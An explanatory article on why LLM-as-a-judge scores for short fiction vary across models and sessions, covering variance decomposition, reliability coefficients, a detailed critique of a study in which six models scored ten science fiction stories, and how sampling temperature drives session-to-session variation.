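# Why language models score some stories steadily and others unsteadily: sources of variance across models and sessions

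## What varies when a story is scored more than once, and how is it measured?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write plausible replies to what users send it. Researchers and companies also use these models to grade writing, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". A model used this way is a judge model. It receives one or more texts with an instruction, such as to rate originality from 0 to 100, and returns a score, a choice or a ranking.

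People use language models to score fiction because the alternatives are poor. Older automatic measures count the words that a text shares with a reference text. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, point out that this works for translation, where several good reference versions exist, but fails for open-ended writing. A new short story has no reference version. Human readers can grade stories, but they are slow and expensive when a researcher has thousands of machine-written stories to compare. So *LLM Review* (2026), a study of ways to make models write better science fiction, had GPT-4o score each story three times, from 0 to 5 on five aspects, including character depth and speculative logic, and reported the average.

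Stories are scored more than once because the scores can vary. A judge model may give a story 78 in one session and 84 in the next, while a second model gives it 65. A session is one independent run on the same material, with no memory of earlier runs. Scores for other stories hardly vary. In *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, Otsuka (2025) had six models each score ten stories seven times, and the raw scores of the least steady story had about 4.5 times the variance of the steadiest. A single figure for how much the scores varied can't explain that gap, because quite different causes can produce the same figure.

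### Scores, choices and rankings

In pointwise judging, the model scores each text separately, using its own scale, as GPT-4o did with the science fiction. A single score is hard to interpret without knowing how the model usually scores, such as whether it often gives 4 out of 5. But because scores are numbers, researchers can average them and study how they vary.

In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two texts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used this method on flash fiction. The judge model saw two stories written to the same prompt, followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was more creative, and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" as the next word. Many pairwise studies record only the winner. For these, the flip rate is a simpler measure than variance. It is the share of repeated sessions that do not give the most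 common verdict, so if seven out of ten sessions favour story A, the flip rate is 0.3.

A full ranking puts every story in order. Otsuka obtained one indirectly by having the models score stories from 0 to 100 under instructions that forbade ties and required at least ten points between the best and the worst story. Under rules like these, a story's score depends partly on the other stories in the set, because raising one score may force a change to another.

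Results in one format are hard to convert into another. The creative-writing benchmark on Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page used a panel of judge models to score short stories from 0 to 10, then switched to pairwise comparisons. Epoch AI stopped updating its data after the final 0–10 leaderboard in August 2025 because the new relative ratings can't be combined with the old scores.

The scoring format also affects how much variance there is to explain. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed about 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers. The judge models disagreed considerably about which chatbots were better under pointwise scoring, but almost none of this disagreement remained under pairwise choice. However, in pairwise choice a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. These figures may not hold for stories.

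### Variance, standard deviation and z-scores

Suppose one model gives a story 70, 80 and 90 in three sessions. The mean is 80. The distances from the mean are −10, 0 and +10, and their squares are 100, 0 and 100. The average of the squares, 66.7, is the variance. Its square root, 8.2, is the standard deviation, which is easier to picture because it is in points, like the scores.

There are two conventions for the averaging. Dividing by the number of scores, *n*, describes the scores in hand. Dividing by *n* − 1 gives a better estimate of how the scores would vary over many more sessions, because a small sample tends to understate that variation. The choice hardly matters with hundreds of scores, but with three, dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* raises a variance of 66.7 to 100. Studies of judge models often run three sessions, and they don't all use the same divisor. *When Consistency Does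 Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) divides by *n*, as do the worked figures below unless otherwise noted.

A z-score restates a score as its distance from the session's average, in standard deviations. Suppose three stories score 60, 70 and 80 in one session and 80, 85 and 90 in another. Their z-scores are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 in both sessions, because the sessions differ only in their average level and in how much of the scale they use. Researchers use z-scores to remove those two differences. However, a z-score describes a story's position within its batch, so if one story's raw score jumps, every other story's z-score shifts too, even though those stories haven't changed.

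### Steady and right are different things

Reliability is the precision of a measurement. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) follows the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which reliable scores contain no large measurement errors. Validity, a separate property, is whether the score reflects the quality its user thinks it reflects.

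One kind of reliability is getting the same answer each time. Debelak and Ziegler note that a user can often achieve this just by changing the model's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Where the output still fluctuates, they recommend sending the same prompt repeatedly and reporting the variance or standard deviation of the scores, though neither changing the settings nor reporting the variation makes the scores more accurate.

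In Tiwari's experiment, two open models scored consistently but matched human scores poorly. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3 percent. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average scores from nine people, at 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is no such relation. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The people agreed with one another almost perfectly, so their scoring is unlikely to explain the mismatch. These were small models, though, and only a fifth of the answers came from writing tasks.

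Human scores for fiction also vary, so a model's poor match with them is harder to interpret. Steady scores are still not evidence that a judgement is right.

### Splitting one score into parts

The standard way to sort out causes is to treat every score as a sum:

**score = overall mean + story + model severity + story-by-model interaction + session residual**

*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) gives the same sum for clinical measurement, with patients in place of stories and raters or instruments in place of models.

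Suppose a batch of stories has an average score of 75 over all models and sessions. One story is generally thought good, and its story term is +6. The model scoring it is harsh and scores everything about 4 points lower than the other models do, so its severity term is −4. (A generous model's severity term is positive.) The model rates this story 3 points higher than its harshness and the story's general standing would predict, so the interaction is +3. In this session, the score is 1 point lower than the model's usual score for the story, so the session residual is −1. The story's score is therefore 75 + 6 − 4 + 3 − 1 = 79.

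A researcher estimates these terms from a grid in which every model scores every story in several sessions. The story term comes from the story's average over all models, and severity comes from the model's average over all stories. The interaction is the part of a model's average score for one story that the story term and severity don't explain, and the residual is the difference between each single score and that average. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) adds terms for the wording of the instruction, which matter when the wording changes between runs.

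### From one score to one story's variance

Now hold the story fixed and ask why its own scores differ. The overall mean and the story term are the same in every one of them, so they drop out. Severity and interaction change from model to model but stay the same through all of one model's sessions. The residual changes every time. If every model has run the same number of sessions, the variance splits exactly in two:

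**one story's variance = variance of the models' averages + average of the variances inside each model**

The first part is the between-model variance, which contains severity and interaction. The second is the within-model variance, which contains the session residual. This split is exact because it is a standard identity for squared distances. *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient* states the identity in its general form for repeated measurements of many targets.

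Two invented stories, P and Q, show what the split is for. Three models score each story in three sessions.

| | Story P | Story Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 69, 70, 71 | 70, 80, 90 |
| Model 2 | 79, 80, 81 | 70, 80, 90 |
| Model 3 | 89, 90, 91 | 70, 80, 90 |
| Overall average | 80 | 80 |
| Between-model variance | 66.7 | 0 |
| Within-model variance | 0.7 | 66.7 |
| Total variance | 67.3 | 66.7 |

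For P, the models' averages are 70, 80 and 90, so the variance between models is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 66.7. Each model's scores are its average and one point either side, so the variance within each model is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.7. For Q, every model averages 80, so the variance between models is zero and all 66.7 is within the models.

Stories P and Q vary for different reasons, although their totals alone make them look equally unsteady. Each model gives P nearly the same score every session, but the models give three different scores. On Q the models agree on average, but any single session can be off by ten points. A fourth session with the same models would therefore add almost nothing to what is known about P, while more sessions would give a more precise score for Q.

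Story Q is tidier than real data, because three sessions this noisy wouldn't average to the same number for every model. With the *n* − 1 divisor, Q's session noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, so an average over three sessions still carries noise of 10 / √3, or about 5.8 points. Three models with no real disagreement would therefore show somewhat different averages by chance. The raw between-model variance always includes some of this noise. The usual correction is to subtract the within-model variance divided by the number of sessions, with both variances computed using the *n* − 1 divisor.

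### Why severity cannot single out a story

A model's severity, such as scoring every story ten points low, adds the same amount to the variance of each story in the batch. Severity may be the largest source of disagreement between models, but it doesn't explain why one story's scores vary more than another's. That difference can come only from the interaction, differences in spread, or session noise that is larger for some stories than for others.

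The variance of a single story's scores includes a third term besides the variances of severity and interaction, which depends on whether the two rise and fall together across models. Suppose P and Q are the only two stories in the batch. The three models' averages over both stories are then 75, 80 and 85, so their severities are −5, 0 and +5, which contribute 16.7 to the variance of each story. The interactions are −5, 0 and +5 for P, in the same direction as severity, and +5, 0 and −5 for Q, which cancel it. The variance is therefore 16.7 + 16.7 + 33.3 = 66.7 for P and 16.7 + 16.7 − 33.3 = 0 for Q. Severity contributes equally to both stories, so the whole difference comes from the direction of the interaction.

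Two stories are too few to tell which one is unusual. If the three models scored fifty more and had the same average over them, severity would be close to zero, and P would be a story on which the models really disagree. If they instead scored those fifty around 70, 80 and 90 respectively, as they did P, then P would be ordinary and Q unusual. P's nine scores are the same in both cases, so the between-model variance of one story can't be interpreted without the rest of the batch, and it helps to subtract each model's average before comparing stories.

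Spread is how much of the scale a judge uses, from its lowest score to its highest. Suppose model A increases the distance between each story and the batch average by half, and model B halves it. A story whose quality is 20 points above average then scores 30 points above average with A and 10 with B, while a story of average quality gets the average score from both. The excellent story's scores vary more, as a terrible story's would, even though each model applies the same rule to every story. In the sum above, this effect is part of the interaction term. Converting the scores to z-scores removes most of it.

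Judge models differ from people in this respect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared eleven models with trained human raters on four sets of English school essays. On two sets, every model compressed the scale, scoring weak essays more leniently than strong ones. The third set showed no such effect, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical model stretched the scale. Compression that all models share would not make them disagree with one another about a story; only differences between their spreads would. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's severity is the same number of points across the whole scale.

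### Why one session per model is not enough

If each model scores each story only once, the data can't separate the interaction between model and story from the session residual. Liljequist and colleagues show that the two then merge into one noise term, whose variance is the sum of theirs. As Anand puts it, "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor".

If each model scores P and Q in only one session, P gets roughly 70, 80 and 90. For Q, each model returns 70, 80 or 90 with equal probability, so the three scores all differ in two cases out of nine. In those cases, Q looks exactly like a story that the models consistently score differently, even though all three have the same distribution of scores for it.

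In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had seven models score short narratives by 30 learners of Chinese, who each wrote two from picture sequences. The models' leftover variance was 0.311, about 30 percent of all the variance in their scores and nearly as much as the 0.345 that reflected differences between the learners. For two trained human raters, the leftover variance was 0.068. Because each model scored each narrative only once, the data can't show how much of the models' 0.311 is settled disagreement about particular narratives and how much would have been different the next day. The models were also of an older generation, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0.

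Repeated scoring measures session noise only if the model generates a new reply each time. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models stored their replies, and at first 99.8 percent of repeated requests returned a byte-for-byte copy of an earlier answer. The measured session noise was therefore zero. Anand caught the fault because each reply carried an identifier. Had those identifiers not been logged, the judge models would have seemed perfectly consistent.

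### What the parts look like in real data

In Sunkavalli's study, each of 12 models scored the same 977 Portuguese school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Differences between essays accounted for 56.7 percent of the variance, differences in severity between models for 16.7 percent, the interaction between model and essay for 14.3 percent, and changes from one run to the next for 7.8 percent. Small effects of essay topic made up the rest.

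Those percentages describe the whole batch. The essay and topic terms are the same for every score of a single essay, so they don't explain why its scores differ. Sunkavalli's figures imply that a typical essay's scores had a standard deviation of about 98 points. Severity accounts for about 42 percent of that essay's variance, interaction for 39 percent (including a small share from models that favour particular topics) and session noise for 19 percent. Roughly four fifths of the variance was therefore between models. This makes the typical essay more like P than Q, though part of the resemblance to P came from severity differences that every essay shared.

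*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a similar pattern with three judge models and quite different material. Scores from different judges had standard deviations of 0.100 to 0.221, depending on the measure, compared with 0.043 to 0.054 for ten runs of one judge. The standard deviations between judges were thus two to four times as large, and the variances roughly five to seventeen times as large. Neither study used fiction, and both report averages over many texts, which can easily hide a minority that behave like Q.

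### Coefficients for a whole batch

Many studies report a single reliability coefficient instead of separate variances. This coefficient, usually between 0 and 1, estimates the share of score variation that reflects stable differences between items.

The intraclass correlation is the most direct measure. It divides the variance between stories by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. Liljequist and colleagues distinguish an agreement form, which counts severity as unwanted, from a consistency form, which ignores severity and measures only whether the stories keep their order and distances. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judge models 50 times each on pairs of answers to 29 questions. It found agreement coefficients of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini, which means that error made up about 42 and 23 percent of the variation in their scores, respectively.

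Cronbach's alpha comes from exam research, where it measures how consistent a test's questions are with one another. In work on judge models, sessions can take the place of questions. Alpha then describes the reliability of the average score across all sessions, so it rises as sessions are added, even if each session is as noisy as before.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier explain why this correction matters with an example of two raters who each use the same one of two labels 95 percent of the time. These raters would agree on about 90.5 percent of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance. Alpha can also be used when some scores are missing, or when the data are labels or ranks instead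 of points.

All three depend on what the researcher counts as error. Kishore simulated a data set of 120 short texts with known variances. Across repeated runs of one model with one instruction, Krippendorff's alpha was typically 0.93. When the same scores were analyzed with the choice of model and instruction also counted as error, the coefficient for a single score was 0.74. This coefficient is closely related to the consistency form of the intraclass correlation.

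### Why close stories give low coefficients

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between stories, so it can fall even when the noise stays the same. Suppose a judge model's scores for any story vary from session to session with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a noise variance of 4. If the stories differ widely in quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the intraclass correlation is 100 / (100 + 4) = 0.96. If they are all about equally good, with a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50.

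| Standard deviation of story quality | Session noise | Intraclass correlation, one session | Cronbach's alpha, three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 points | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 4 points | 2 points | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 point | 2 points | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Both rows describe the same judge, but common rules of thumb rate it excellent in the top row and useless in the bottom one. The bottom row does show a real problem, since a judge whose scores wobble by 2 points can't reliably order stories that are 1 point apart. This problem depends on both the judge and the batch, and doesn't mean the model has become erratic.

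*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. A version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no data was 0.52 for its verdicts and also 0.52 for the correct verdicts, which contain no judging errors. Zhu then ran a simulation that held the judge's error rate at its measured 4.72 percent and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. This version of alpha compares the ten points with one another, while the table above compares sessions, but a narrow range of quality affects both in the same way. Anand found the same effect among ten leading chatbots of similar strength, where differences between the chatbots accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 percent of the variance in scores on three of four question sets.

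Stories that have already passed some selection, such as a prize shortlist or the output of one good model, are likely to be close in this sense. A low coefficient for such a batch is hard to interpret without the standard deviations in points. Ranking judge models by coefficients from studies that used different stories also makes little sense.

Even a well-reported coefficient can't show which story is unsteady, because it pools the noise of the whole batch. Liljequist and colleagues' formulas assume that every item's noise has the same variance. If P and Q are in one batch, the pooled within-model variance is 33.7, a standard deviation of 5.8 points, but the separate standard deviations are 0.8 for P and 8.2 for Q.

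## What did the study of ten science fiction stories find, and how far can it be trusted?

The most direct evidence that some stories are scored less steadily than others comes from a study by Otsuka, an independent researcher who set out to describe language models as literary critics with tastes of their own. The study is small and its headline figure needs correcting, but its appendix contains enough numbers to check the main claims and calculate several things the paper doesn't report.

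### Ten stories in one prompt

Otsuka used ten original science fiction stories, translated from Japanese into English and between 1,279 and 3,832 words long. Because the stories were original, the models had probably not seen them, or any reviews of them, during training. The six judges were ChatGPT-4.5 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 and Notebook LM from Google, Grok3 from xAI and Sonnet4 from Anthropic. Each scored every story in seven sessions on May 23, 2025, giving 42 scores per story and 420 in all. These models are now several generations old.

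Each session's prompt contained all ten stories, labelled A to J, without titles. The model had to act as a literary critic and give each story one score from 0 to 100, based on structure, originality, emotional and aesthetic resonance, and overall literary quality. It also wrote a comment of two or three sentences on each.

The prompt banned ties and required the scores to span at least ten points. The ban shaped the scores more, since ten different whole numbers already span at least nine. A model that found all ten stories equally good still had to rank them, and nothing would keep that ranking the same in the next session, so some of the variation may come from the prompt's rules. The prompt also told the models to judge each story independently, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on ties.

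The length of the prompt may also have mattered, since the ten stories add up to about 23,000 words. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) found that commercial models scored whole books inconsistently even at temperature 0, the least random setting, and that this was less of a problem with short stories. It attributed the inconsistency to long texts giving a model more chances to focus on uncertain or irrelevant details. If that is right, putting all ten stories in one prompt might produce less steady scores than using ten separate prompts, but nobody has tested this with these stories.

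### How steady was each model?

The models differed enormously. The table gives Otsuka's figures for each.

| Model | Cronbach's alpha, seven sessions | Average correlation between two sessions | Significant t-tests, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook LM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45 |
| Grok3 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 35 |
| Sonnet4 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 24 |
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 10 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 4 |
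| Gemini 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1 |

Two single sessions of ChatGPT-4.5 typically correlated at only 0.28, so someone who ran it once would have learned little about how it would order the stories the next time. Its alpha of 0.69 is higher because it measures the reliability of the average of seven sessions.

The tests in the last column almost certainly compared pairs of stories, although the paper describes them as comparisons between sessions. The paper gives the number of tests as "10 stories × C(7,2)", where C(7,2) is the number of ways to pick two sessions out of seven. That is 21, so the formula gives 210 tests. The table reports 45, which is the number of ways to pick two stories out of ten. Notebook LM also has 45 significant differences out of 45, although its seven sessions were identical and so can't differ from one another. If the tests compared stories, Grok3 consistently scored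 the two stories differently in 35 of the 45 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 did so in one.

The paper's agreement figures are also easy to misread. For Gemini 2.5, it reports 85.7 percent agreement on the top three stories and the same on the bottom three. If 85.7 percent of session pairs had identical top threes and identical bottom threes, the average correlation would have to be above 0.5, but it was 0.10. All the agreement figures are multiples of 1/21, so they may count the pairs of sessions whose top threes share at least one story. The top threes of two random rankings of ten stories share at least one story 71 percent of the time.

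Notebook LM's perfect consistency is also suspicious, because its seven identical sets of ten scores may be stored copies of one answer, as the answers to Anand's repeated requests were at first. Otsuka lists caching as a possible platform effect but doesn't test for it. If the answers were cached, the study has data from one Notebook LM session instead of seven.

Notebook LM and Gemini 2.5 are also related. Notebook LM is a research tool built on a Google model, and Android Central's *NotebookLM gets Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025) reported three weeks before the experiment that it had moved to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The steadiest and the least steady judges in the study therefore came from the same model family. They may not have been the same version, since *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) announced a new Flash preview on the day of the sessions. Still, the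 gap between alphas of 1.00 and 0.35 is probably due more to how Google ran the two products than to a difference in how the models judge fiction.

### Which stories varied most?

These are the published figures for the stories.

| Story | Words | Mean score | Lowest and highest | Raw variance | Z-score variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,291 | 83.3 | 48–94 | 111.8 | 1.05 |
| B | 3,832 | 87.8 | 66–95 | 38.6 | 0.52 |
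| C | 1,962 | 86.1 | 76–97 | 25.5 | 0.50 |
| D | 1,671 | 86.6 | 71–93 | 24.9 | 0.51 |
| E | 1,998 | 83.7 | 66–92 | 36.5 | 0.62 |
| F | 3,225 | 85.4 | 61–95 | 45.3 | 0.72 |
| G | 3,068 | 85.4 | 65–95 | 61.2 | 1.26 |
| H | 1,279 | 83.9 | 71–93 | 35.2 | 0.81 |
| I | 2,145 | 85.2 | 60–95 | 78.5 | 0.98 |
| J | 1,765 | 80.0 | 56–96 | 90.9 | 0.93 |

The main claim is that variance differed between stories by a factor of up to 4.5. Otsuka says this figure comes from z-scores, but it is the ratio of the raw variances, 111.8 for story A and 24.9 for story D. The z-score variances range from 0.50 for story C to 1.26 for story G, a ratio of 2.5. Much of the raw gap therefore reflects differences between sessions in overall harshness or in how much of the scale they used.

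The choice of measure also changes which story looks least steady. Story G ranks fourth by raw variance but first by z-score variance. Stories A, G, I and J have the four highest variances by both measures.

The raw gap remains when each story's lowest score is removed. Story A's lowest score, 48, accounts for about 27 percent of that story's variance, a large share for one score out of 42. But without the lowest scores, A, J, I and G still have the largest variances, in the same order, and the ratio between the largest and smallest variances only falls to about 4.3.

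### How little the sessions agreed

The mean scores of the ten stories all lie within 7.8 points of each other, while a typical story's scores have a standard deviation of about 7.4 points. The mean scores therefore vary less from story to story than a single story's scores vary across sessions and models.

The z-scores allow a cleaner estimate, which the paper doesn't make. If each session's scores were converted using that session's own average and standard deviation, the z-scores have a variance of about 1 in every session. Part of that variance comes from differences between the stories' averages over all sessions, and the rest comes from each story's movement around its own average. The second part is the z-score variance in the table, which averages 0.79 over the ten stories. That leaves only about 14 to 23 percent of the variance for a ranking that all the sessions share, depending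 on whether the conversion divided by *n* or *n* − 1.

The same numbers imply that two sessions from different models correlated at only about 0.06 to 0.16 on average, compared with roughly 0.5 for two from the same model. The models agreed on little except that they all rated story J low.

Later work on fiction found much better agreement. *SAGE* (2026), a system that scores the literary quality of narratives in several rounds, compared GPT-5-mini with Claude Sonnet on 30 stories. The two models' scores correlated at 0.775, though Claude's were about half a point lower. The models, stories and instructions all differed from those in the ten-story study, so this isn't a replication. The stories may also have varied more in quality, which would raise the correlation. But the result does show that agreement between two models scoring stories is not always near zero.

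### Did the models disagree, or did each one waver?

Otsuka doesn't separate between-model from within-model variance, but the appendix makes a rough separation possible.

The paper includes a principal component analysis, which condenses many sets of scores into a few underlying patterns. Its tables give each story's position on the four main patterns and how closely each of the 42 sessions follows them. Multiplying these together gives approximate z-scores for every story in every session. They are approximate because the four patterns account for only 76 percent of the variance, and they are most accurate for Notebook LM and Grok3 and least accurate for the models whose scores varied most. The table shows the average z-scores over seven sessions for the four least steady stories, where 0 is an average story in the batch.

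| Story | ChatGPT-4.5 | Gemini 2.5 | Notebook LM | Grok3 | o3 | Sonnet4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| G | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 | +1.6 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| I | +0.8 | −0.2 | +1.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| J | −0.9 | 0.0 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

Grok3 and Sonnet4 scored story A above average in all seven of their sessions, while ChatGPT-4.5 and Notebook LM scored it below average in all seven of theirs. Story G is the least steady by z-score, largely because Grok3 scored it well above average every time, while Sonnet4 scored it below average in six of seven sessions. Differences between the models' averages account for about two thirds of the z-score variance for story A and 60 percent for story G. These two stories resemble story P in the earlier example, except that the disagreement is in z-scores, so it can't come from some models scoring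 more harshly overall.

Stories I and J look more like story Q. Differences between the models' averages account for only about two fifths of the variance in their z-scores, so most of the variation is within models, though the approximation is too rough to be confident about the exact share. On J, no model's average was above the batch average, and the variation was in how far below average the story scored.

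Otsuka also sorts the sessions into five "evaluation patterns" and compares them to schools of criticism. All seven Grok3 sessions fall into one group, which fits that model's steady scoring. The number five is less secure, because neither of the two grouping methods Otsuka tried separated the sessions best with five groups. On a scale where 1 is the best possible separation, one method did best with four groups (0.420, against 0.418 for five) and the other with seven (0.421, against 0.417 for five). The seven identical Notebook LM sessions also count as seven points in the same place, which makes the sessions look more neatly clustered than they are.

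### Length and low scores

Length does not explain why some stories were scored unsteadily. In the published table, a story's word count has a correlation of 0.01 with its raw variance and 0.04 with its z-score variance. The longest story, B, is one of the steadiest.

Stories with lower mean scores varied more, with a correlation of about −0.6 between mean score and raw variance. A ceiling on the scores would produce this pattern. Every story's highest score was between 92 and 97, so the practical maximum seems to have been in the mid-90s. A story that usually scores 88 therefore has less room to move up than one that usually scores 80.

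This correlation is weak evidence. With only ten stories, one this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. It weakens to about −0.5 without story J, or to about −0.45 with z-score variance. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since a few very low scores will both lower a story's mean and raise its variance.

### Could the gap between stories be chance?

Even if all ten stories were equally steady, their measured variances would differ somewhat by chance. Hartley's F-max test, a standard check for whether variances differ by more than that, divides the largest variance by the smallest and compares the ratio with a critical value. Chance alone would produce a ratio above the critical value only 5 percent of the time. The critical value depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of independent scores per story minus one.

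The result depends on how many of the 42 scores count as independent. If all of them do, there are 41 degrees of freedom. For ten groups, the table in Stat Trek's *Hartley's Fmax Test for Homogeneity of Variance* gives critical values of 3.29 at 30 degrees of freedom and 2.30 at 60, so the value at 41 is about 2.8. The raw ratio of 4.5 is well above that, but the z-score ratio of 2.5 is below it. The raw ratio would also pass at the stricter 1 percent level, for which *Fmax Distribution*, another table for the same test, gives 4.0 at 30 degrees of freedom.

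However, the scores came from only six models, and seven sessions of one model are not independent of each other. If each model counts once, there are 5 degrees of freedom and the critical value is 26.5, far above both ratios.

The truth is somewhere between these extremes. For a ratio of 4.5 to pass, the test needs about 20 degrees of freedom. By a rough calculation, 42 scores from six models provide that many only if less than about two fifths of a story's variance lies between the models. In the reconstructed z-scores, the average share is about half, which gives about 16 degrees of freedom and a critical value slightly above 5. Raw scores also include differences in the models' severity, which would probably raise the share. In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, the share was about four fifths. So the 4.5-fold gap probably doesn't pass a fair version of the test.

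The test also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, but for nine of the ten stories the lowest score is further from the mean than the highest. It further assumes that the stories' scores are unrelated, but the ban on ties linked all the scores in a session.

The split over story A is still real, since Grok3 and ChatGPT-4.5 scored it on opposite sides of the average in session after session. But the test doesn't show whether six other models' scores would also differ more on A and G than on C and D.

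### The stories' places in the prompt

The paper doesn't report shuffling the stories between sessions. If the stories always appeared in order from A to J, the effect of a story's position in the prompt can't be separated from the effect of its content. Position affected Anand's pairwise comparisons, and it may have affected the scores here too.

The stories' position in the prompt is a plausible explanation for part of the pattern, and the design can't rule it out. The three largest raw variances belong to stories A, I and J, which are the first and the last two. If position had no effect, the chance that the top three would be exactly these is 1 in 120. That figure overstates the evidence, because several other combinations would have looked just as much like an effect of the prompt's beginning and end. Story B, which came second, was fairly steady, and story G, which came seventh, had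 the largest z-score variance, so the case for a position effect is weaker still.

Running more sessions in the same order would not show whether Grok3 has a lasting preference for story G or tends to favor whatever comes seventh, because both would produce the same pattern of scores.

### What in the stories might have caused it?

Otsuka concludes that features of the stories may influence how much the models diverge. This is a reasonable guess, but Otsuka doesn't test it. Apart from word count, he or she reports no measurements of the stories, such as how ambiguous their endings are, how unusual their style is or how hard their plots are to follow. There are also no human scores to show whether readers disagreed about the same stories as the models.

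The paper's language analysis doesn't fill this gap because it covers the models' comments instead of the stories. It uses TF-IDF, which finds words that are frequent in one set of texts and less common in others. Notebook LM's comments stood out for words such as "consciousness" and "identity", o3's for "prose" and "pacing", and Grok3's for "literary" and "aesthetic". These differences suggest that the models emphasized different things, which could lead them to disagree about a story with elegant prose and a thin idea. But the analysis doesn't link any word to a story's score, and a model may use characteristic words whatever score it gives.

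The same applies to the paper's suggestion that the models' tastes come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, training in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behavior. Testing that would require versions of one model with and without this training, but all six systems were finished commercial products. For most of them, Otsuka couldn't see or change the temperature.

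The paper links to its data on Zenodo, a public research archive. With the individual scores, one could replace the approximate z-scores above with exact ones and recalculate the variances with Notebook LM counted once. There is no known replication of the study or published reply to it. An exact repeat is no longer possible, because Bin Shafqat (2026), in *Do better research with NotebookLM*, announced that Notebook LM now runs on Gemini 3.5. A new experiment could still give the same ten stories to current models in a different random order each session. If the scores for A, I and J then became as steady as the rest, their places in the prompt were probably the cause, though the change of models would leave some doubt.

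## Why does one model score the same story differently in different sessions?

In Otsuka's study, ChatGPT-4.5 ranked the same ten stories quite differently from one session to the next. Sessions differ mainly because a language model normally makes a long series of random choices as it writes its reply, and the score is one of them.

### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a number. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the steps. The model first computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

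**probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / sum of exp(*zⱼ* / *T*) over all tokens *j***

Here *z* is a token's logit and *T* is the temperature. The software draws a random number to pick one token, so a token with a probability of 0.2 comes up about one time in five. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose these tokens are the scores 8, 7, 9 and 6, which a judge model might give a story out of 10. The table shows their probabilities at three temperatures, and how much the score would vary over many sessions.

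| Temperature | Score 8 | Score 7 | Score 9 | Score 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.64 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.86 |

The logits are the same in every row. A higher temperature only raises the probability of the less likely scores. At temperature 1, this story would get different scores in two sessions 53 percent of the time, even though the model and story were unchanged, because each score is one draw from the same distribution.

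A researcher who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need to sample verdicts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* read the probabilities directly in its comparisons of flash fiction. This method captures the whole distribution only if the model gives its verdict before writing anything else.

### How early words steer the score

Judge models often write a critique before the score, and many current models write reasoning before they reply, even when the reply is a single number. Each token they write becomes part of the text they use to compute the probabilities for the next token. The probabilities for the score therefore depend on what the model happened to write in its critique or reasoning.

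Suppose that in half its sessions, a model begins by praising a story's restrained ending, and its scores average 84. In the other half, it begins by criticizing the ending as abrupt, and its scores average 76. Within each half, the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. As with variance between and within models, the two parts add up. The variance is 16 between the halves and 4 within them, for a total of 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Four fifths of the variance comes from how the critique opens, which can affect the score only if the model writes the critique first.

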